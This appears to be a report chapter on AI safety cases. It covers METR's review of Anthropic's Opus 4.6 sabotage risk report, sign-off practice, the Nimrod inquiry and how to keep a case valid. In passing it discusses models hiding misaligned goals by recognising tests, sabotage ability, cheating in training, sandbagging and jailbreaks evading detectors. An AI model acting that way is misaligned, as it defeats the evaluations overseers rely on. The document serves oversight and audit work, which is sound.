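METR can agree with a claim even when it finds Anthropic's argument for it weak, because its agreement can rest on other sources. Anyone who cites METR's agreement should therefore also cite the rating for rigour.

METR also judged the five redactions by four criteria:

1. **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
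2. **Justification:** whether the publicly stated reasons are right.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether a redacted passage matters to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had marked each of the five redactions with a footnote. It cited intellectual property for four, but METR found that one of those contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic cited public safety for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would disadvantage Anthropic without helping the public much to understand the risk, though Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself. METR concluded that the redacted material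 hadn't greatly influenced its findings.

These criteria tell a reader much more than a statement that the redactions were "appropriate". A reader who trusts METR now knows roughly what is missing and that it didn't determine the result. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on risks from AI agents inside four companies, METR writes only one sentence about redactions, stating that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. That sentence covers materiality, probably the most useful of the four criteria, but not whether the companies had good reasons for their redactions.

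Anthropic could also redact sensitive information from the reviews, and METR could indicate where. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of Opus 4.5. The issue concerned Anthropic's public claim that the two models were similar enough for Opus 4.5's record to be reassuring. METR disagreed, partly because of what Anthropic had told it privately, so the public can see both opinions but not the facts behind them.

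Anthropic's veto over the whole review was a more serious restriction. METR could tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, so if Anthropic had used the veto, outsiders could at least have noticed that a review was missing. In future, METR wants Anthropic's control to be limited to redactions.

### What METR concluded

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The labels in the two reviews add up as follows:

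| | Text of 11 February | Text of 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with significant problems in rigour | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Claims METR agreed with | 9 | 10 |
| Claims METR mostly agreed with | 5 | 4 |
| Claims METR was uncertain about | 1 | 1 |
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Issues resolved in private correspondence | 3 | 2 |

METR rated the information "sufficient" for every claim on which it assessed adequacy, though it raised a few minor issues. Its main complaint was that Anthropic drew overly strong conclusions from evidence it had generally presented clearly. METR defines a significant issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without changing the key conclusion, and a critical issue as one that does change it. It found no critical issues.

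A developer could easily misrepresent METR's review by quoting its verdict on only one of two related claims. METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. But METR's main objection to the whole report was that this assessment might not be sensitive enough to detect such goals, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. METR addressed this under a separate claim, that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It rated that claim "uncertain".

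In both of METR's tables, the uncertain claim is about hiding "misaligned goals", but on page 8 of the public report Anthropic limits it to "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because a model might be able to hide a minor bad habit but not a consistent plan. METR may have shortened the claim or taken it from another passage, so a reader would need to check which version METR was uncertain about.

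METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone. The main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic had promised the risk report to avoid relying on subjective judgements of ability, but an important part of the report's argument depended on this survey.

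METR also wanted Anthropic to restore a condition from its 2025 report. The conclusion about sabotage at other AI companies assumed that no other major developer was using a Claude model at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this out of the conditions for applying the 2026 assessment to later models. Yet in the 2026 report, Anthropic expects major technology companies, in some cases including other frontier developers, to use Opus 4.6 substantially. This is a good reason to state the condition where a later reviewer will check it, though it doesn't prove the condition is false.

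METR wrote that it would be less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR could reasonably consider that evidence in March, but Anthropic didn't have it when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the original release decision less strongly than it supports the conclusion about risk.

### What METR learned privately

Answers that the public can't read weakened or resolved some of METR's objections. One objection concerned training environments, the exercises a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.5 to score each environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage a model to seek power or pursue goals far beyond its task. No score was above 18, though a footnote in the Anthropic report excludes "a small minority of environments where the grader failed to run".

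Anthropic told METR privately that this minority was 4%, that people had done a basic check of those environments, and that the environments didn't seem more worrying than the rest. Partly because of this, METR reduced its objection from significant to minor. It also published the figure, which Anthropic had not made public when it disclosed the failure. The total number of environments would also help, because a few people can properly read 20 environments (4% of 500) but not 4,000 (4% of 100,000).

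Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage ability whose results are in the system card. The problems meant that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. METR became slightly less concerned about the model but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments, and both reactions seem right.

An overstated score for a dangerous ability might seem harmless, since it makes a developer more cautious. But the next model's score will be compared with it. If the real figure for Opus 4.6 was 15% and the card gave 20%, a successor that scored 20% would appear to have made no progress. (These percentages are invented.)

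In its review of the February text, METR marked three issues as resolved by private correspondence, and a public reader can learn something different about each:

- METR had wanted Anthropic to give the model's score on a test that Anthropic considered unreliable. Anthropic confirmed that the score was low. METR reported this, so readers know the answer but not the number.
- METR had suggested analysing transcripts to see whether the model put its reasons for cheating into words. Anthropic replied that it generally did, and METR dropped the issue. Readers know the answer, but it is Anthropic's word.
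- METR had wanted to know why the model refused less often to help with AI safety research. Anthropic gave it some information about the cause. Readers know only that METR was satisfied.

METR's labels make these cases much easier to audit, because if METR had deleted the issues, nobody outside would know it had raised them. But only the first answer led to a change in the report that METR considered enough to justify removing the entry from its March review.

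The redaction criteria don't cover answers that a developer gives the reviewer privately. METR wrote that it hadn't assessed whether Anthropic should have included each privately shared fact in the risk report. This gives developers an incentive to mention an awkward fact in Slack instead of including it in the report and redacting it, because the reviewer will judge the redaction but nobody has to judge the omission. A reviewer could close this gap by applying the same four criteria to every private answer that changed a rating.

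### Whether the public documents caught up

Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two significant and six minor issues, along with one that it had already marked as resolved. METR reprints all of them in an appendix, but readers need the 3 March text to check whether the removals were justified. When METR (2026) published the reviews, it expected the public report to be updated to match that text in content, though not necessarily in wording. It promised another review if any differences materially affected its opinions, and recommended that readers use its review of the February text.

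That recommendation was sensible, because a copy of the public report on Anthropic's server still contains two passages that METR quoted in one of the removed objections. In that objection, METR argued that misaligned goals could come from training stages other than reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have answered this by adding text elsewhere in the March version, or it may have posted a newer file at another address. The copy has no date or version number on its cover and no changelog at the front, so a reader can't easily tell which version it is.

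METR's March review also contains a possible inconsistency. METR removed its objection that Anthropic should state, preferably in testable form, what abilities a model would need for sabotage. Yet in the summary, METR still criticizes a relative lack of testable predictions about the long tasks that the model could complete. Anthropic may have fixed one problem and not the other, or METR may have forgotten to update the summary. The revised risk report would probably show which.

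The system card has better version control. It opens with a dated changelog that records even tiny corrections, such as a change to a general knowledge benchmark score from 53.1% to 53.0% on 17 February. But the changelog has no entry up to 6 March for the problems with SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test, although METR had described them in the reviews it sent to Anthropic two days earlier. Anthropic may have corrected the result in a later edition, but until then, people who read only the card had no warning about the problems.

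Old editions of the card also remain online, including an Anthropic copy at a different address whose changelog stops at 10 February. This copy helps anyone checking an old citation, but a reader who follows an old link to it won't see the later corrections. A safety case should therefore give the date of the last changelog entry as well as the title.

The card's results don't all come from the same checkpoint, either. Anthropic says the results are for the final model unless otherwise specified, but many dangerous-capability scores come from whichever version did best. This is a cautious way to estimate danger, but anyone citing one of those scores should name the version that produced it.

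### The pilot review of 2025

METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025. METR went further in that review to check what Anthropic told it. It asked Anthropic to answer its assurance checklist and to let it interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack. METR completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is encouraging but weak evidence. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

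METR's follow-up questions were more useful because they led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Without the follow-up, METR's review might have repeated Anthropic's honest mistake. METR's 2026 appendices describe many follow-up questions but no checklist or employee interviews.

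The pilot also handled one set of redactions better. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how its models differed in capability, and Anthropic added details to the public report. METR called these the only redactions material to its assessment.

The 2026 reviews are easier to audit in another respect. An earlier draft of the pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published review listed 3 and 9. METR gave those totals but published only the final review, so outsiders can't see everything it dropped. In 2026, METR published a review of each version and a list of the differences.

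### A miscounted answer in the automated research section

Later in February, Anthropic's new policy led to a second document, the *Risk Report* (2026), which covers chemical and biological weapons and automated research as well as sabotage. Its sabotage section has the same four general claims and eight pathways as the earlier report, but it also discusses other models, including a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. Anyone writing a safety case should check the text before applying METR's ratings from one document to the other. The *Risk Report* also has a fully redacted appendix, which METR didn't discuss in its review of the section on automated research.

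In its review, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this. METR agreed because of its own evaluations and the model's public record, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report. Citing the review as "METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion" would therefore be accurate, but would almost certainly mislead readers about how well the report supported that conclusion.

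The evidence was mainly the same survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer to the crucial question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. The survey's title also mentioned the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

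Five employees had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them but didn't question the count.

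The count was wrong. While METR was reviewing the section on automated research, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered no. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but METR rated the presentation of the result a significant issue. The accurate summary was 15 answers below 50% and one person who hadn't directly answered. One answer out of 16 doesn't change much, especially in such a coarse survey, but the error had already passed from Anthropic's account into an outside review. A safety case that cited both documents would have appeared to have two sources for the wrong count.

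METR again published two reviews. This time the updated one reflected changes that METR only expected Anthropic to make, including a correction of the miscount, so METR removed the miscount from its list of issues before any corrected report existed. METR explained this clearly and recommended the original review, but anyone who cites the updated one needs to check that Anthropic made the correction. Anthropic still had a veto, though it redacted nothing.

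Outside review of later reports isn't guaranteed. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but hadn't.

### Which references pass

The five criteria give different results for a public reader and for METR, mostly because their access differs. The table shows each reference in the sabotage report and its reviews as it stood when METR published in March.

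| Reference | Public reader | METR |
|---|---|---|
| From the risk report to the system card | Partly passes: named and public, but the reader must note the edition, and the card had no warning about SHADE-Arena | Partly passes: METR knew about SHADE-Arena but repeated the survey miscount |
| From the risk report to the redacted passages | Fails on access, though METR's opinion covers scope, reasons and importance | Passes |
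| From METR's reviews to Anthropic's private answers | Fails: no list, no dates, and often no content | Partly passes: METR had the answers but not always the records behind them |
| From METR's March review to the revised risk report | Fails on access: the date identifies the text, but the reader doesn't have it | Passes |
| From a safety case to METR's February review | Passes if the case cites the date and the ratings for rigour | Passes |

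The last criterion, that someone takes responsibility for relying on a document, is harder to score. METR, as an organisation, takes responsibility for its conclusions and marks many of the places where private information affected them. But neither review lists which team member read which document, so a later auditor would have to ask.

Most of the checks that fail for public readers could be fixed without revealing dangerous secrets. Anthropic could publish the revised report with the same redactions and a changelog, and add the SHADE-Arena problems to the system card. METR could number and date Anthropic's private answers and state for each whether it saw a record or only a reply. The public still couldn't read the five redacted passages, but METR examined those more systematically than any other part of the chain.

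## Signing off on a case and keeping it valid

A signature on a safety case can mean that the signer thinks it is accurate, thinks it follows the rules, or accepts the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for military equipment, uses a separate verb for each. People who *agree* a document confirm that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. People who *endorse* it assert that it meets policy, procedures and good practice. The person who *authorises* it permits its issue and accepts responsibility.

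For Model M, the head of biosecurity might agree with the biological section and a compliance officer might endorse the whole case, but neither would have accepted the risk of releasing the model. Only someone with the power to stop the release can accept that risk. Three signatures together look reassuring, so the page should state whether each signer agreed with a section, endorsed the whole case or accepted the risk.

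The ministry also points out that nobody can approve the body of evidence itself. People sign the safety case report, which summarises the evidence at a particular time. An executive who signs the Model M case is therefore approving the developer's account of Firm H's work, and the signature doesn't change how reliable Firm H's results are.

A system card's approval is harder to interpret because the person who cleared the text for publication may not be the one who accepted the risk.

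### Who approves a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from approval. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. The statement "OpenAI's safety committee approved the model" could therefore refer to a recommendation, a decision or just the absence of an objection.

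Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. That qualifier seems fair, because outsiders can verify the power only if the committee uses it and somebody discloses that it did.

OpenAI's governance framework doesn't commit the company to publishing the advisory group's recommendation or its own written justification for accepting a model's risks, so the public may learn the outcome but not whether leadership followed the advice. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August. A safety case should cite the version in force on the day of the decision.

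The first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, and GovAI notes that Anthropic kept this commitment in the versions up to 2.2. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, which is different from approving a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, though for now Anthropic makes that decision about its own models.

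Google DeepMind reviews safety cases internally before some launches. Anyone who cites such a review as evidence needs to know which body did it, when, which version of the case it covered, and any conditions attached. Including these four details would improve every developer's published sign-offs without helping an attacker.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

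BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, which a training company has put online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". (The two figures don't add up to 70%, because some hazards were in both groups. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was one of them.)

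At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work properly and deliberately didn't disclose how much was still open. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and later classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and then also signed off without having read any of BAE's reports.

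In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". He also said that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely to the manufacturer, but this account omits the third phase. Even an author's summary of his own report can lose a detail, so a safety case should cite the report itself.

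Haddon-Cave blames much of this on a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe that have little reason to open an attachment. AI developers could easily reason the same way about a model that resembles its predecessors.

The signatories had BAE's reports and could probably have counted the entries marked "Open" in less than an hour. But with three organisations involved, each could assume that another had done the reading. A sign-off that relies on attached documents should therefore state what the signer personally read. QinetiQ had read none of the reports and could hardly have signed a form that required it to say so.

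A longer safety case wouldn't have helped. Excessive length is the first of twelve shortcomings that Haddon-Cave lists in military safety cases. He quotes Lord Cullen's view, from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that a case can refer to the methods and to where the details are. That works as long as somebody reads the material it refers to.

He also quotes a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor who confirms that every link in the Model M case opens and every hash matches could make the same mistake. Careful reading can still catch some errors without a site visit. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares Nimrod with a butcher's food-safety plan that made a physically impossible claim about how quickly meat cooled. Inspectors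 failed to question the plan before an outbreak.

### Accepting, limiting or declining

A reviewer who can only approve or reject will feel pressure to approve a case with one gap in it. Four outcomes give more room:

| Outcome | What justifies it | Example for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence supports every claim the decision needs, and no open question could change the result | Resellers suspend accounts, and a new cyber trial covers M-31 with its web browser |
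| Accept with conditions | Somebody can close the remaining gap with a step that others can check and enforce | Each reseller must pass a suspension test before it gets access |
| Accept for a narrower use | The evidence supports some uses and not others | Only customers with the developer's own accounts get the model, without a browser |
| Decline for lack of evidence | A claim the decision needs is still "not established" | The only cyber trial used M-27, and nobody has done a bridging test |

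If an auditor declines to sign off on a case for lack of evidence, the record should give that reason so that readers don't mistake the decision for a finding that the model is dangerous. The reason affects what the developer has to do next. The developer would need better safeguards if Institute K had watched M-31 take over the simulated network, but would need another test if Institute K had tested only M-27.

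Approval with conditions is the easiest outcome to abuse. "The developer will test M-31 with a browser within 30 days of release" is a plan to collect evidence, and the public could be using the model for up to 30 days before that evidence exists. The UK Ministry of Defence asks who needs to know about a caveat, how it will be enforced, whether it creates new hazards, and whether several caveats could interact badly. For example, one condition might require the developer to look for repeated dangerous requests over a month, while another, meant to protect privacy, requires it to delete conversations after a day. Meeting the second condition would make the monitoring useless.

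Removing a condition needs the same approval process as adding it. Otherwise a product team could add the browser in July because people vaguely remember that the problem was fixed.

The ministry treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case, and leaves the decision whether to use the equipment to the official responsible for operating it. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable precaution, senior officers must record in writing why they are accepting it, such as military necessity. AI companies should also keep the verdict on a safety case separate from the decision to release the model. A board may have reasons to release a model after a reviewer has declined the case, but it should record those reasons under its own name and leave the reviewer's verdict unchanged.

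Whether to sign off on a case also depends on the decision it supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a decision-maker at a company called RobotCorp who must choose whether to fund more work on a coding agent. The safety case argues only that the agent could be shown to be safe once certain controls and evidence exist. Accepting that case would justify the funding, but it would be wrong to cite it later as approval to deploy the agent.

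### A model reliance statement

Suppose that Institute K has now finished its report and retested M-31 without a browser. The developer's sign-off could read:

> I authorise the release of Model M, checkpoint M-31, to customers who log in with our own accounts. I do not authorise the web browser or sales through resellers.
>
> I read three documents in full: Firm H's *Red-Team Assessment of Model M* (report 17, version 1.2, 3 May), Institute K's *Cyber Range Trial* (final version, 24 May) and our own *Account Suspension Test* (version 2.0, 28 April). I relied on section 4 of Firm H's report, page 9 of Institute K's, where M-31 failed in all 60 attempts, and section 2 of ours.
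>
> Our head of biosecurity compared Firm H's account of the two successful tasks with the transcripts. Nobody here read the transcripts of the other 18 tasks or Institute K's logs. Firm H and I both took our training team's word that nobody trained M-31 to underperform in tests.
>
> Firm H asked for two more weeks and warned on page 30 that a longer test might have found more. I refused the extra time, for the reasons in note 4, and I accept that risk.
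>
> Two questions in the evidence register are still open: whether the cyber result holds with a browser, and whether resellers suspend accounts. This release excludes both.
>
> This authorisation ends on 29 November. It ends sooner if we change the checkpoint, safeguards or tools, if an evaluator corrects or withdraws a report named here, or if an incident casts doubt on a claim.
>
> Firm H and Institute K answer for their findings. I answer for relying on them.
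>
> Ines Marlow, chief safety officer, 29 May

The third paragraph is the hardest to write, because a company's lawyers may not want a list of what nobody checked. It is also the most useful to the next auditor, who can start with those 18 transcripts. A reader can also use the number of attempts to bound the success rate. Sixty failures in a row give a 95% upper bound of about 4.9%, by the formula used earlier for Firm J.

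The sentence about refusing Firm H's request follows a UK Ministry of Defence rule. The safety case has to record how its authors considered specialist advice, who reviewed it and what they did as a result. A responsible person who doesn't follow independent advice must justify the decision with evidence. If advisers keep raising a safety point and the project keeps discounting it, somebody more senior must endorse the refusal. The responsible person must also consider all the advice together, which is sensible because three reasonable refusals can still add up to a weak case.

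An independent reviewer would need a different statement, because it can describe what it read and what it thinks of the argument but can't authorise the release.

### What reopens a sign-off

Nimrod also shows why a safety case needs attention throughout a system's life, as Feakins and colleagues urge. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave calls this a missed "wake up call".

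The UK Ministry of Defence lists events that should lead to a revision of the safety case, such as modifications, new uses, accidents, inspection findings, and the outsourcing of safety work. It also wants people to keep trying to refute the case while the equipment is in service. If new evidence undermines an accepted argument, the Ministry says they should question the whole case and, if the case is weakened seriously enough, take the equipment out of use.

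For an AI model, the evidence register is the quickest way to find out what an event affects:

| Event | Where to search | What it would reopen for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| A new checkpoint, M-32 | "Tested" and "Released" | All three entries |
| A web browser | Every entry, including those that mention no tools | The cyber claim, and probably the biological one |
| A new suspension system | "Tested", "Released" and the evaluators' assumptions | The suspension claim and Firm H's result, which assumes suspensions |
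| Institute K corrects its report | "Document" and "Version" | The cyber claim, and every case that borrows it |
| A developer's assurance turns out to be wrong | "Rests on" | Every outside report that accepted it |
| A customer gets help with a weapon | "Claim" | Any claim that would be false if the account is true |

Searching the register for "browser" would find only the entry for Institute K's trial and miss Firm H's test, even though a model that can look things up may also do better on Firm H's planning tasks. A reviewer therefore has to treat a blank field as a possible match.

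The search should continue upwards from each affected entry to the claims that depend on it, and then to every reliance statement that cites it. If Institute K only corrects the spelling of a name, somebody can note that in the register and close the entry the same day. But if it withdraws the report, the cyber claim returns to "not established", and the developer must decide what to do with a model that people are already using.

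Every authorisation should also have an end date, because other people can develop better prompts and tools that make the evidence outdated even if the developer changes nothing.

### Dynamic safety cases

Buhl and colleagues describe how some developers of safety-critical systems write the safety case before they build the system and keep updating it. A dynamic safety case also ties claims to data that the developer collects while people use the system. If a measurement crosses a set level, somebody has to review the related claim.

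*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows why that level should be well below the danger point. The case has to hold for as long as the developer needs to notice a rising risk and reduce it. The paper uses one month, which it describes as an arbitrary stand-in for each developer's own conservative estimate.

Suppose that Model M's developer considers 10 successful misuse attempts in every 10,000 conversations the most it can accept, and that the rate doubles every two weeks after a new jailbreak starts to spread. If the developer needs four weeks to react, the rate will double twice in that time, so the alarm has to go off at 2.5. If it needs eight weeks, the alarm has to go off at about 0.6, which may be too low to distinguish from noise. A faster response can therefore do as much for the safety case as a better filter. (These numbers are invented.)

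The reaction time should include the time approvals take. If engineers can fix the filter in two days but the committee that must authorise the change meets monthly, the case should allow for a month.

Monitoring counts only the misuse that the developer detects, so a jailbreak that also evades the detector would not show up in the measured rate. Regular red-teaming of the live system can partly make up for this. A person should also sign each change to a claim, even if software updates the evidence.

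OpenAI has a simpler arrangement that developers could adopt without new software. It says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk has materially changed, and use the results to decide whether to add safeguards or write a new report. Because the word "may" makes these evaluations optional, a safety case that depends on them should specify which event makes an evaluation compulsory.

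### How long to keep the records

Where no law sets a period, the UK Ministry of Defence advises keeping safety cases for five years after it disposes of the equipment. If it sells the equipment, the documents go to the new owner. Counting from disposal makes more sense than counting from launch, because people can question a case for as long as the system is in use. The EU Code's ten-year minimum starts when a model goes on the market. For a model released in 2026 and retired in 2034, the Code's minimum period ends in 2036, while the ministry's would end in 2039.

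A developer may have to keep the records for a safety case after retiring the model. If it has published the weights, copies will stay in use after it stops supporting the model, so the records have no natural end date. If the case for Model M Lite cites the evidence for Model M, the developer has to keep that evidence for as long as the Lite case relies on it.

The file should include every version of the case, the cited reports, the register, the reliance statements and any correspondence that changed a conclusion. It should also include cases that a reviewer declined. The ministry keeps the safety cases of options it has rejected. For AI, keeping declined cases also lets an auditor compare them with the accepted one and see whether the evidence improved or only the wording did.

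Some of this material is dangerous to store. To be able to repeat an old test, a developer must also keep the old checkpoint, which somebody could steal. Contracts can also limit how long the developer may keep material. If Firm H's agreement requires both sides to delete the transcripts after a year, the developer should find that out before citing them.

### Whether releases can wait

Developers can reasonably object that this process is too slow. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case took three months, and a model can be out of date by then. A developer that waits while its competitors release their models may lose customers, and its safer model may reach fewer people.

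The Nimrod case took about four years and still missed the fatal hazard, so a slow process isn't necessarily careful. Quick checks would have exposed the gaps in the case. A developer can also do much of the work early, by agreeing assumptions with specialists and building the register during training, and leave the bridging tests and final reading until the checkpoint is ready. Release schedules aren't fixed either. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

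The main answer is proportionate review, which matches effort to risk. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, a safety case can be a few pages for low-risk equipment or as extensive as a nuclear licence requires. One report can cover several minor variants, with an appendix for each. An AI developer could likewise write one case for a family of models and add a page for a version that differs only in its interface.

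Proportionate review works less well for changes to the model itself, because somebody has to decide that a change is minor before anyone has tested it properly. That person often works for the team that wants to release the model. A quick test may not show whether the change is minor. If a new checkpoint fails a dangerous task 20 times out of 20, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 14%.

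Small changes also accumulate. If each of ten updates raises the rate of dangerous answers by 10%, no single update looks alarming, but the rate ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰). Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last fully reviewed version, not with the one before it.

A quick review of the most dangerous abilities may not be useful. The developer can then release the model to a small group of customers for whom the existing evidence is good enough, and finish the review before releasing it to everyone else. If the developer lacks the evidence for even a limited release, it will have to delay the release.
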